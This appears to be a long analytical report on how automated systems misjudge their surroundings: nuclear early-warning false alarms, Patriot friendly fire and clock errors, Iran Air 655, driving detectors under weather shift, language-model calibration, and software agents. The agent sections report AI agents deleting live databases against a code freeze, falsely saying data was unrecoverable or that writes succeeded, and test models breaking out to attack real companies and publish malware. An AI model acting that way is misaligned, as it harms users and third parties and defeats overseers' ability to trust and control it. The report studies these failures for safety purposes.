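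The most recent of the four was on 25 January 1995, when Russian radars detected a research rocket launched from Norway to study the northern lights. Its speed and altitude resembled those of an American Trident missile. Petrov's reasoning about small numbers would have been less reassuring here, because an attacker might have fired one missile first to set off nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere and blind the radars. But Russian satellites watching the missile fields in the United States showed no launches. Norway had announced its rocket in advance, though the notice probably never reached the radar operators. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear briefcase" during the alarm, but Podvig doubts this.

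A second sensor is useful only if it can detect the attack in time. Radars cannot confirm a launch until the missile rises above their horizon, so officers who wait for them lose minutes they may need later. In 1995, Russia also had no reliable way to detect submarine-launched missiles coming from the Pacific, so a lack of warnings from there was little evidence that no missiles were coming.

After 1983, the Soviet Union apparently dedicated another satellite, in a different orbit, to watching the American missile fields from a second angle. Both satellites used infrared sensors, but sunlight was very unlikely to reflect straight at both at once. Different sensors give no protection against a fault in a computer that handles all their data, which is an example of common-cause failure. The direct lines from sensors to command posts mattered in 1980 because they bypassed the faulty chip.

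### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. In 1991, one battery failed to stop a missile because its software kept time inaccurately. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18 and a British Tornado. The US Army confirmed three deaths.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reports that Patriot misclassified one target as a ballistic missile and another as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The batteries had no orders to shoot down aircraft in that war. But they had orders to stop ballistic missiles and to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, so firing would have been correct if the classifications had been right.

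Patriot's computers displayed their conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The system could also send a coded signal asking an aircraft to identify itself as friendly, but the board found that this identification system worked very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot batteries also had weak links to other radars and sometimes to their own headquarters, so crews had little independent evidence to check an icon against.

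Friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the 30 days of the campaign, and Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, which is more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. Suppose friendly aircraft fail to answer the coded signal 10 per cent of the time, and enemy missiles never answer. A missing answer then raises the odds that a target is an enemy missile tenfold, but on that evidence alone the target is still more than 400 times as likely to be a friendly aircraft.

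Patriot batteries fired at eleven targets in total, nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft. The two shootdowns therefore made up 18 per cent of engagements, the same share that the US Army Research Laboratory reports, but amounted to only about one for every 20,000 friendly flights. The board estimates that there were millions of occasions on which one of the roughly 60 batteries in the region might have observed a friendly aircraft. Even a tiny chance of misclassification each time could be expected to produce some shootdowns.

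Operators could intervene, but the Patriot system worked largely automatically and the Army had trained them to trust the software. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) says that operators had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years. Some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had declined.

The Defense Science Board recommends giving operators more control but accepts that a heavy missile attack would require the automatic design. In such an attack, pausing to check each target could let a missile through. Over Iraq, most objects in the sky were friendly aircraft, so pausing would usually have been safer.

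An American F-16 pilot made the opposite mistake during the same war, taking a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site. The pilot fired on the battery, but nobody was hurt.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew, who were in a gun battle with Iranian boats at the time, mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter. Some reported that it was descending towards the ship, but the ship's radar and computers had tracked it largely correctly, and the recorded data showed it climbing after take-off.

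In the 1983 alarm, a person corrected the computer's misreading of the evidence, whereas the Vincennes crew misread a computer estimate that was better than their own. The crew were already under fire, so they had some reason to expect an attack, and this expectation works like the higher prior in the crisis example. It should have made them more willing to believe weak evidence of an attack, but it should not have changed what they reported from their screens. The airliner's steady climb was evidence against an attack, but the crew read it as a descent, so it could not correct their expectation.

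### Machine learning and control over launch

Machine learning might improve early warning by recognising false signals that written rules miss. The Soviet Union sent its satellites' raw data to the ground, and Forden and colleagues note that over the years this created a detailed record of natural infrared signals. A neural network trained on such a record might learn to tell sunlit cloud from a missile's exhaust. It could also compare data from many sensors within seconds, which would give leaders more time to consider the result.

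Suppose a learned system cut the false-alarm rate from one every 1,000 days to one every 100,000 and still detected 99 per cent of attacks. A single alarm on an ordinary day would then mean a 9 per cent chance of an attack, up from 0.1 per cent. In a crisis, it would mean a 99 per cent chance.

Such a low rate would be very hard to verify. The system would need to run for about 820 years without a false alarm before anyone could be 95 per cent confident of the rate from experience alone. Developers could test it on recorded and simulated data instead, but the result would depend on whether those data included the rare conditions that cause false alarms. The 1983 alarm came during the Soviet system's first September in regular service. A network trained only on data from the system's earlier months would have had no examples of the autumn alignment of sun, cloud and satellite.

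There are no recordings of a real nuclear attack either. Developers would have to train the network on test launches and simulations, and an attacker might behave differently from both. The 99 per cent detection rate would therefore be an assumption too.

A more reliable system might also make operators less sceptical. Podvig argues that the poor reputation of Soviet warning systems helped prevent disaster, because operators tended to treat strange signals as malfunctions. If a system went ten years without a false alarm, its operators might be much slower to doubt the next one. Like the Patriot crews, they might lose the skill to check it.

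If a learned system merged satellite and radar data into a single probability of attack, officers could no longer tell whether the two sensors agreed. In 1979 and 1980, officers exposed the false attacks by comparing the computers' conclusions with separate readings from the sensors. They could still make this comparison if a learned system only sorted signals for closer inspection and left those readings available.

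Public policy has concentrated on who decides to launch. In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. In the 1980s, Soviet officials had discussed a mode of their reserve command system, Perimeter, that might have ordered a retaliatory launch automatically if nuclear explosions had occurred and contact with the leadership was lost. Podvig reports that the idea lacked support among the leaders and that the system never operated this way.

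Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has reserved the right to use nuclear weapons on receiving reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia or its allies. In 2024, the government extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Russia could therefore launch on warning data alone, without waiting for an explosion. Podvig suggested in 2025 that the wording may be meant to keep adversaries uncertain and that the underlying procedures have probably not changed.

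A commitment to human control over the launch decision still allows AI to assess whether an attack is happening. A president with only a few minutes to decide could hardly repeat the analysis, and might approve a launch based on a wrong assessment. Hart and Goldwater recommended in 1980 that the United States keep the job of judging whether it was under attack separate from the job of responding. If a learned system helped with both, the same error could affect the warning and the advice on how to respond, even if different officers were in charge of each.

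## Software agents that misread the computer systems they work in

A software agent works inside computer systems, where it might edit a website's files, query a company's database or test a network for weaknesses. Most such agents now rely on a large language model, a neural network trained on text to predict what comes next. Their surroundings are files, programs and accounts, which they can misjudge as a self-driving car can misjudge traffic.

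### How a language model forms a view of its surroundings

The model only reads and writes text. An ordinary program gives it the developer's instructions, the user's request and a record of what the agent has done so far. The model then writes the next step, such as a command to create a folder. The program runs the command, adds the output to the record and calls the model again. This repeats until the model writes that the task is finished.

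An agent's picture of its surroundings comes partly from its instructions, which may state that a certain database holds test data, and partly from the output of its tools, such as a list of files or an error message. The model fills in the rest with assumptions from its training, such as that a command to create a folder normally works.

Most of these agents have no separate component for state estimation, and no part of them has to produce an explicit probability. A single network serves as both the beliefs $\hat{b}_t$ and the policy $\pi$, as in end-to-end driving. Investigators can read some reasoning that many models write out before they act, but it may not match whatever determined the choice.

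A software agent usually gets a new reading only when it runs a command that produces one, whereas a self-driving car's cameras send images continuously. If someone renames a file after the agent has listed the folder, the text the agent is working from still contains the old name. But the agent's readings are much cleaner than camera images, which rain can blur. The agent is more likely to go wrong because it doesn't look, looks in the wrong place or misreads clear output.

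The program that runs the model can also fail to pass on information the model needs. In a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, copied by frontpage, one user described coding tools that cut off most of a command's output, left out a file he had asked them to send, or gave the model no sign that a command had failed.

Other users in the discussion described agents that worked from outdated or incomplete information. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, damaged a file and said it would delete it and rewrite it from memory, but the text it could still access no longer included enough of the original. Claude, a model made by Anthropic, started a job that the user's list already marked as done, and deleted the existing files first. Nobody has verified these accounts, but in both, the agent deleted files before checking whether it could or needed to replace them.

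### A folder that was never created

On 21 July 2025, Google's coding agent Gemini CLI lost the files of Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*. Gupta was trying out "vibe coding", in which a user describes software and an AI writes it. He had asked the agent to move the files from his earlier experiments into a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project". Slashdot, quoting Mashable, reports that he then couldn't find the folder on his desktop.

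The agent issued a command to create the folder, treated it as successful and went on to move the files. When it could not find them afterwards, it apologized at length, writing that the first command had probably failed and that it had "misinterpreted as successful" the moves that followed.

Exactly how the files disappeared is uncertain. Gupta attributes the loss to the Windows command for moving files, which can also rename them. If the destination folder doesn't exist, the command treats its name as a new name for the file. Each file would then have received the same name and overwritten the one before, leaving only the last. Gupta acknowledged that he knew almost nothing about these commands and had used AI to help with the analysis. Programmers on Hacker News disputed his explanation. One wrote that Windows refuses to move several files onto a single file name, and another that the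 process would have left a file with the folder's name, and no such file appeared in the record.

It is easier to show that the agent made a mistake than to explain how it happened. Commands normally return a number that shows whether they succeeded, and listing the folders would have shown whether the new one existed. If losing the files would waste an eight-hour working day, a check that takes about a second saves time on average whenever the chance of losing them without it is above about 1 in 29,000, provided that the check would prevent the loss.

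But the agent may not have been able to look. It reported that security limits confined it to the project folder, and the new folder was supposed to be outside that. One programmer wondered whether the same limits had also stopped the agent from creating the folder. If so, a restriction meant to protect Gupta's other files had also kept the agent from checking its own work. It could still have stopped and asked Gupta whether the folder was there.

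Nothing in the accounts suggests that the agent was trying to do anything other than what Gupta had asked. Moving the files into the folder would have been correct if the folder had existed, so this is about as clear an error of fact as the car's failure to detect a cyclist.

### The wrong folder and the wrong database

An agent can also run a working command on the wrong target. In July 2026, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI explained a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files while working in Codex, the company's coding agent. Many computers store the location of a user's personal folder in a variable called HOME. According to his explanation, reproduced in Willison (2026), the model tried to make HOME refer to a temporary folder, then deleted the user's real folder by mistake.

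Sottiaux does not describe the mistake in more detail. The change to HOME may have applied only to the command that made it. HOME would then have referred to the user's personal folder again, and a later command to delete HOME would have deleted everything in that folder. He found that the problem was most common when users had given the agent full access to the computer, without a sandbox (a confined area for running programs) or an automatic review of its actions.

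The deletion that Jason Lemkin reported in July 2025 is harder to explain. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. He had spent nine days building an app with the AI agent of Replit, an online platform for writing and running software, when the agent deleted his live database. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

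Developers usually test changes on a copy of a database while customers use the live one. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the live database and that this "should never be possible". In the same post, reproduced by NDTV, he said Replit had begun to separate test and live databases automatically. Without that separation, an agent could destroy real data by running a command that would be routine on a test copy. Replit's agent may have mistaken the live database for a disposable one, but no published record confirms this.

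That mistake would explain only part of what happened. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" to stop all changes to the live system. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* reproduces an exchange in which the agent afterwards quoted an instruction from the project's files, "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". As quoted, the instruction made no exception for test data, so an agent that followed it would have asked first, whichever database it thought it was using.

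The agent may have given the instruction too little weight, or the instruction may have been missing from the model's input when it ran the command. Being able to quote the instruction later shows only that the agent had access to it by then. If the instruction was in the input all along, the deletion was a failure to follow it, and a more accurate understanding of the database would not have been enough to prevent the deletion.

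The agent then told Lemkin that he could not recover the data. The Stack found that Replit's introductory guide described a rollback feature that restores an earlier version of an app, including its database. An article quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that Replit did recover the data. SaaStr accuses the agent of trying to conceal what it had done and puts the word "lied" in quotation marks. The agent may instead have produced a plausible answer without checking the feature. Lemkin appears to have believed the agent, and Hackaday repeated the claim that no rollback existed. An agent's misjudgment can therefore mislead the people repairing the damage.

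An agent's explanations after the event are weak evidence for another reason. One programmer on Hacker News argued that asking a model why it did something is pointless, because it will only produce what a person might say in its place. Another replied that the model can at least read the session record, which may be very long or hidden from the user, and may find a failed command or missing output. Both points seem right. A model can help locate the failed step, but its account of why it took that step is a reconstruction. The Uber car in Tempe recorded its classifications as it drove. The nearest equivalent in a language model is the reasoning it writes before it acts.

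### Real companies taken for part of an exercise

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports Anthropic's investigation into how its models gained access to the systems of three real organisations while the company was testing how well they could hack. In each test, a model had to break into a simulated computer and find hidden information, known as the flag. The prompt said that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments.

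According to Anthropic, the models used a connection that was already open, although Fortune (2026) reported that they "broke out" of their testing environment. Anthropic contrasts this with a breach that OpenAI had disclosed nine days earlier, in which OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Having to defeat a barrier gives an agent some evidence that people meant to confine it, whereas an agent that has read that there is no internet could reasonably infer that anything resembling the internet is an imitation included in the exercise.

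The people who build such exercises also try to make them realistic, so a convincing company website is about as likely in a simulation as outside one and does little to distinguish them. Suppose the instructions justify a 1 per cent chance that a target is real. If the model then finds something that is ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, the chance rises to about 9 per cent. If attacking a real company is 20 times as bad as needlessly abandoning an exercise, the model should stop under the threshold rule once the chance reaches 4.8 per cent. At 9 per cent it should therefore stop, even though it is probably still in a simulation.

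Early in one run, Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing malicious software to a public registry, from which programmers download code, would be a real attack if it were on the real internet, and "NOT okay". It then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, and uploaded the software. The software was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from it to reach more of that company's systems.

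The model had poor reasons for concluding that its environment was staged. It did not recognise the organisations that vouched for the identity of the websites it visited, although they were genuine. It also took the date on the systems, which was in 2026, as proof of staging. But a model's training data end before its release, so in real use it should expect later dates and some unfamiliar names. The correct date was at least as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, so it should not have made the model less confident that the target was real.

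When automated scanners began to install its software, the model did not reconsider and took them for scripted parts of the exercise. The overconfident Kalman filter similarly discarded correct readings because they disagreed with its prediction. Uploading the software had also required many steps to open an account, and Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised by then that the registry was real. Anthropic adds that the model should not have gone to such lengths whatever it believed about its environment.

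A false belief explains less of what Claude Opus 4.7 did. The fictional company in its exercise had the same name as a real website. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. It obtained login details and access to a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but continued the attack.

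In two of these runs, the model reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. By then it correctly believed that the company existed but was wrong about having permission to attack it. Anthropic concludes that, in general, models which recognised a real system continued because they assumed it belonged to the challenge, but it describes this reasoning in only two of the four runs. In the other two, a mistaken belief may explain why the attack began, but Anthropic gives no specific evidence that such a belief explains why the attack continued.

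The third model, an internal one built for research, scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It noticed only after gaining access that the machine was in an online account with no connection to the exercise. It then concluded that the target was real and stopped. Its earlier false belief that the target wasn't real explains the breach well, because the model stopped when that belief changed.

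Only the newest of the three models stopped on its own. Anthropic says this is consistent with newer models responding better, but cautions that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. The models were given different exercises and saw different signs that their targets were real, and the newest model's result comes from a single run.

Human decisions caused much of what happened. The prompt gave the models false information and set no limits on where they could look for the flag. Neither company had properly checked the internet connections or watched the logs in real time. Anthropic had also left out the safeguards it normally adds to released models, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. Anthropic thinks a clear list of permitted targets would probably have kept the models off the internet.

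Anthropic's staff shared the models' false belief that the test machines were offline, so they had little reason to search the records for attacks on real companies. The first of the three incidents happened in April 2026, but Anthropic discovered them only in late July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review its tests. The two affected organisations it managed to contact had not noticed anything.

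Anthropic concludes that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which means giving the models the right aims. The company stands to benefit from that conclusion, and it was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's own evidence supports the conclusion best for the research model and least for Opus 4.7. Mythos 5 falls in between because it misjudged where it was, but also went ahead on weak evidence after recognising how serious the consequences would be if it was wrong.

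### Whether agents check before they act

These incidents can't show how often agents fail to check their surroundings, because a skipped check usually does no harm and nobody reports it. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and found breaches in six, or about 1 in 23,500. That rate excludes any run in which a model wrongly assumed it was offline but found the flag on the intended machine and never reached a real company's systems.

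Testers could directly measure how often an agent checks its work by making a command fail without an obvious error message and counting how often the agent looks at the result before it continues. They would have to count from the computer's logs. In *Antigravity bug* (2026), a user of Antigravity, a coding tool from Google, reported that the tool had accepted changes to his files without writing them to the disk. He said the agent still reported success and supplied test results and confirmations that the files existed. If this unverified report is correct, a tester who relied on the agent's account would have counted checks that never took place.

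According to the user's report, the agent failed because it treated a temporary copy of the file system as the real one. Anthropic's models made the reverse mistake and took real systems for simulated ones. In both cases, more checks inside the same environment might not have helped. An agent that looks for its new files in the temporary copy will find them there, and a model that expects a realistic simulation can interpret almost anything it finds as part of the simulation.

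A useful check has to test for the specific harm an action could do. One programmer on Hacker News reported that Claude tried to return a project to its last saved version without first checking that this would erase only Claude's own changes. A list of files would have shown that the project was there, but not whether it contained someone else's unsaved work.

Giving an agent better aims would not remove mistakes of this kind. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, separate misalignment from what they call "pure malfunctions". They expect that malfunctions might still happen occasionally even if researchers solved alignment, because it is hard to guarantee in advance that they won't. They therefore recommend limiting an AI system's access and permissions. In the Codex deletions, for example, the model's confusion about a folder was most likely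 to destroy a user's files when the user had given the model access to the whole computer.

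## Why these errors are harder to predict than ordinary software faults

Conventional software can also misjudge the world. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia looked for an Iraqi Scud missile in the wrong part of the sky and never fired at it. The Scud hit an army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. Engineers had written every instruction in the battery's software, and it still made a state-estimation error, in this case a miss. But an engineer who read those instructions could have calculated in advance when the battery would start to miss.

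### The clock at Dhahran

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) describes how the battery tracked a missile. Once the radar had detected something like a Scud, the software used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would be next. The software then processed only the echoes from the range gate, a small area around that point.

The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. To convert the count to seconds, the software multiplied it by 0.1, which a binary computer cannot store exactly because the digits never end:

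$$0.1 = 2^{-4} + 2^{-5} + 2^{-8} + 2^{-9} + 2^{-12} + \dots$$

The computer scientist Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), explains that the software kept only the first 23 binary places. The first terms it dropped were $2^{-24}$ and $2^{-25}$, where the same pattern starts again 20 places further along. The dropped terms therefore add up to $0.1 \times 2^{-20}$, or about 0.000000095 seconds for each tick of the clock. In 100 hours the clock ticks 3.6 million times, so the calculated time falls short by

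$$3{,}600{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 2^{-20} = \frac{360{,}000}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.3433 \text{ seconds}.$$

GAO gives the same figure and estimates that the range gate shifted by 687 metres as a result, which implies a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At Mach 5, the speed GAO gives elsewhere, the shift would be about 575 metres, which is still far too much.

A slow clock should not have mattered, because the tracker needs only the time between two radar pulses, and both times would be slow by almost the same amount. Skeel found that an update had stopped these errors from cancelling out. When engineers adapted the 20-year-old program to fast ballistic missiles, they added a more accurate way to convert the clock time, but put it in only some of the half-dozen or so places that needed it. The software therefore subtracted a slow time from an accurate one, which added the full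 0.34 seconds to the calculated time between pulses.

The Patriot's error grew at a constant rate, so a short run was enough to predict the error in a long one. On 11 February, the Army's Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. The system loses a Scud when the shift reaches 50 per cent, which takes 20 hours at that rate, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

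The engineers released a correction on 16 February, but it reached Dhahran on the 26th, the day after the attack. Army officials had assumed that crews did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time, and never worked out how long a system could safely run. On 21 February they warned crews about "very long run times" without giving a number. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

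The fault was therefore predictable. Engineers had found it two weeks earlier, but nobody finished the calculation. GAO later confirmed the cause by reading the machine instructions and checked the Army's correction by repeating the key calculations, but neither method works well on a system that learned its behaviour from data.

### Specifying a pedestrian

A tester could calculate that the Patriot clock should read 360,000 seconds after 100 hours. Nobody can write an equally exact rule for "pedestrian", which would have to cover someone pushing a bicycle, sitting in a wheelchair or carrying a mattress. A rule for "missile attack" would have to cover attacks that no country has tried. Developers instead train a neural network on labelled examples, and the network may label them all correctly using a different rule from the one the developers intended.

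*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) discusses research showing that image classifiers rely partly on patterns that people cannot see. These patterns also help classify images from other collections, so they are not flukes of the training set. But someone can change the classifier's answer by altering these patterns, without visibly changing the picture. In some cases, changing one pixel is enough. Researchers can train classifiers to avoid such patterns, but this makes them somewhat less accurate. A developer who looks through the test images cannot see which patterns the classifier used.

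Even a mathematical specification can have gaps. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra try to solve a list of unsolved conjectures in geometry. Two of its answers exploited the absence of conditions in the written problems. In one, nothing ruled out setting a certain quantity to zero, which left a trivial equation. The answers were correct for the problems as written but did not solve the ones the mathematicians had meant to pose. A written description of a pedestrian would surely have more gaps of this kind.

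### Parameters in place of instructions

Nuclear and aerospace engineers estimate the risk of an accident by dividing a system into parts. If a pump fails once in 100 attempts, and so does an independent backup, they will fail together about once in 10,000. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) note that a similar method works for traditional software with well-defined modules. They argue that it does not work for neural networks, which nobody can yet divide into parts with separate functions, despite much research.

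The Patriot's engineers could have searched the program for every place where it converted the time. A detector's response to a cyclist at dusk depends on millions of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusted together and that also affect its response to everything else. An engineer can print out all of them and still not know whether the detector will find the cyclist. The practical way to find out is to run the detector on an image, but the result is only weak evidence of how it will respond to a slightly different image. Engineers could have estimated the Patriot's error after 20 hours from its error after eight, but a network's errors do not usually follow such a simple pattern.

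This also makes repairs harder to check. Stanford HAI explains that in cybersecurity, companies list each known weakness, rate its severity and issue a patch. In machine learning, the weakness may lie in how the model learned the task, so there may be no faulty line of code for engineers to replace.

### Unfamiliar conditions

Distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system learned from and those it encounters in use, can cause errors that cannot be predicted from its original test results. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on images of clear daytime driving and tested them in other conditions. The table shows scores out of 100 for YOLO11m, the most accurate of the five on clear days. The scores reflect both how many objects the detector finds and how many of its detections are correct.

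| Object | Clear day | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 83 | 83 | 78 | 84 | 65 |
| Person | 64 | 57 | 49 | 58 | 42 |
| Truck | 63 | 66 | 50 | 39 | 6 |
| Bus | 62 | 69 | 30 | 26 | 14 |

Averaged over the four kinds of object, the five detectors' scores were 50 to 63 per cent lower at night than in the daytime. Trucks, buses and people had almost the same score on clear days, so a developer who saw only those scores could not have guessed that rain would halve the score for buses but lower the score for trucks by only a fifth. Mahin and colleagues attribute the differences to the objects' size and shape and to how well they stand out in poor light. The training images may also have contributed, since they contained about 140,000 cars but fewer than 3,000 buses.

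Some of these figures are rough because the night images contained only 22 trucks and 57 buses. The clear-day images also came from a different collection, and scores for buses were higher in fog than on clear days, so weather and light are probably not the only differences between the two sets. Commercial developers train on night images too, so a robotaxi should do much better in the dark. But developers can only add the conditions they think of, and the designers of the Soviet warning system had not allowed for a rare alignment of sun, cloud and satellite.

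Developers also have to choose how confident a detector must be before the software acts on a detection. According to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), two earlier studies set this threshold using familiar images and kept it for unfamiliar ones, so neither could guarantee a particular miss rate in the new conditions. In one study, most errors on unfamiliar images were misses.

### Confidence and accuracy

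Unfamiliar conditions would be less dangerous if a system's confidence always fell along with its accuracy. Its own figures would then predict how often it was going to be wrong. This is what calibration measures: a well-calibrated system is right 80 per cent of the time when it states 80 per cent confidence. Researchers often sort a system's answers into groups by stated confidence and calculate the expected calibration error,

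$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_k - \text{confidence}_k\bigr|,$$

where $n_k$ is the number of answers in group $k$ and $n$ is the total. An ECE of 0.2 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 20 percentage points on average.

In the weather tests, the three YOLO detectors had an ECE below 0.03 in every condition, so poor calibration is not inevitable. The ECE of Faster R-CNN, an older design, rose from 0.20 on clear days to 0.28 in rain, and that of DETR, which uses the same kind of network as language models, rose from 0.44 to 0.58 at night. However, ECE covers only the objects that a detector reports, because those it misses have no confidence score. A detector with a low ECE can therefore still miss most pedestrians. YOLO11m found 55 per cent of the people in the clear-day images and 36 per cent of those at night.

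For language models, the results depend heavily on the questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked how confident they were in each answer. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Guessing among four options with 25 per cent confidence scores 0.1875. The two best models scored 0.103, but five of the 15 did worse than guessing. The score also rewards accuracy, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

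On questions they had no way to answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day, the best models usually stated about 25 per cent confidence. Models' stated confidence is less reliable when a question looks answerable. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models are overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. On questions about unfamiliar cultures, *MSQA* (2026) found that most models were right only 20 to 50 per cent of the time when they stated more than 90 per cent confidence.

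Khaitan and colleagues tested how well ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra could predict whether it would solve open problems. The model chose 100 conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50 per cent chance of settling. Five that it described as open had already been solved in published work. The researchers removed these and other unsuitable problems, which left 87. The model's average forecast was 61.7 per cent, which implies about 54 solutions, but it found nine. Its forecasts were often high because it mistook a promising first step for a full proof.

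The way the model chose the problems probably exaggerates its overconfidence. If its estimates contain random error, the problems it rated above 50 per cent will include many for which its estimate was too high. But an agent that takes on only the tasks it expects to complete selects them in the same way, so the result may still apply to such agents. The forecasts did help to rank the problems, as the model solved 4 of the 17 it rated at 75 per cent or higher and 5 of the other 70.

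Overconfidence matters when it leads an agent to act when it would otherwise have checked. An agent that is 96 per cent confident a database is a disposable copy may delete it without asking, even if it is right only half the time at that level of confidence.

*Blind Spots* (2026) comes closer than quiz questions or conjectures to testing how well agents judge a computer system. Before each task on a computer's command line, the researchers ask a model five times for its chance of success, then compare the average with how often it succeeds. The model receives only the instructions and cannot look at the computer first, so the test does not show whether its confidence would drop after a command failed without an error message.

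Developers can train models to state better probabilities, but *CALIBER* (2026), which proposes one such method, reports that calibration on unfamiliar kinds of question remains difficult. Many researchers do not measure calibration at all, although *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that most benchmarks already provide the necessary confidence scores and judgements of whether each answer is right.

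### Updates and longer plans

The incomplete update to the Patriot software shows that a change to explicit code can be dangerous too. But a reviewer could have listed the places that needed the new routine and checked each one. Retraining a network may change all of its parameters at once, and the new version may be better on average but still fail in some situations that the old one handled correctly.

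Wisakanto and colleagues argue that an AI system's past failure rate is a poor basis for predicting its future failures. Newer models aren't always better, either. In tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst Brier score of any model, 0.367, behind Google's previous generation of models. A company that switched to it could have ended up with a less reliable agent without changing its own code.

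Software agents are also hard to predict because nobody lists their possible actions in advance. A driving system ultimately steers, brakes or accelerates, whereas an agent on a command line could follow $10^{20}$ different sequences if it chose among only ten commands at each of 20 steps. Testers can try very few of these, and the agent may follow a harmful one that no risk assessment included.

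Greater ability can make a false belief more harmful. Suppose an agent is following a 20-step plan based on a mistaken belief about its surroundings. If it completes each step 90 per cent of the time, it reaches the end in 12 per cent of attempts. At 99 per cent, it reaches the end in 82 per cent. The weaker agent usually fails before it can do all the damage. Claude Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation, for example, could do harm only because the model was capable enough to open an account on a real software registry. A more capable agent may also be better at noticing that its belief is false, so greater ability could increase or reduce the harm overall.

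### Hundreds of millions of miles

If developers can't derive a system's errors from its code, they can try to measure how often they happen. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND study, calculated how much driving this would take. In 2013, American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a self-driving car has a chance $F$ of causing a death in any one mile, the probability of driving $n$ miles without one is $(1-F)^n$. Testers can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher than $F$ once this probability falls to 5 per cent:

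$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-F)} \approx \frac{3}{F}.$$

With $F$ at 1.09 in 100 million, the test requires about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If someone died during the test, the cars would need to drive further.

| What testers want to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
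|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if none occur in testing | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20 per cent lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Road testing can measure the rate of ordinary crashes fairly quickly, but it is very slow to measure the rate of deaths because they are much rarer. Kalra and Paddock contrast road testing with the testing of a part such as an airbag, which engineers can do in a laboratory because they can define and recreate the conditions the part has to work in.

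Fleets have grown since 2016, when Google had 55 test cars. One of Waymo's recalls in 2026 included 3,871 cars. If each drove 100 miles a day, together they would cover 275 million miles in just under two years. But the calculation assumes that the chance of a death per mile stays the same, and a software change may alter it. If the company replaced the software every two months, each version would drive about 24 million miles. Driving that far without a death would show only that the version's death rate was below about 13 per 100 million miles, which is nearly 12 times the human rate.

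Miles driven before an update still provide some evidence about how the car will drive after it. If engineers change one explicit rule, they may be able to show that the rest of the software works as before, in which case most of the evidence still applies. They can rarely show this for a retrained network. They can test it on old recordings and in simulation, but those tests include only the situations that someone recorded or thought to simulate. Road testing is also limited to the situations the car encounters, so millions of miles in dry, sunny cities provide little evidence about how it will drive in snow.

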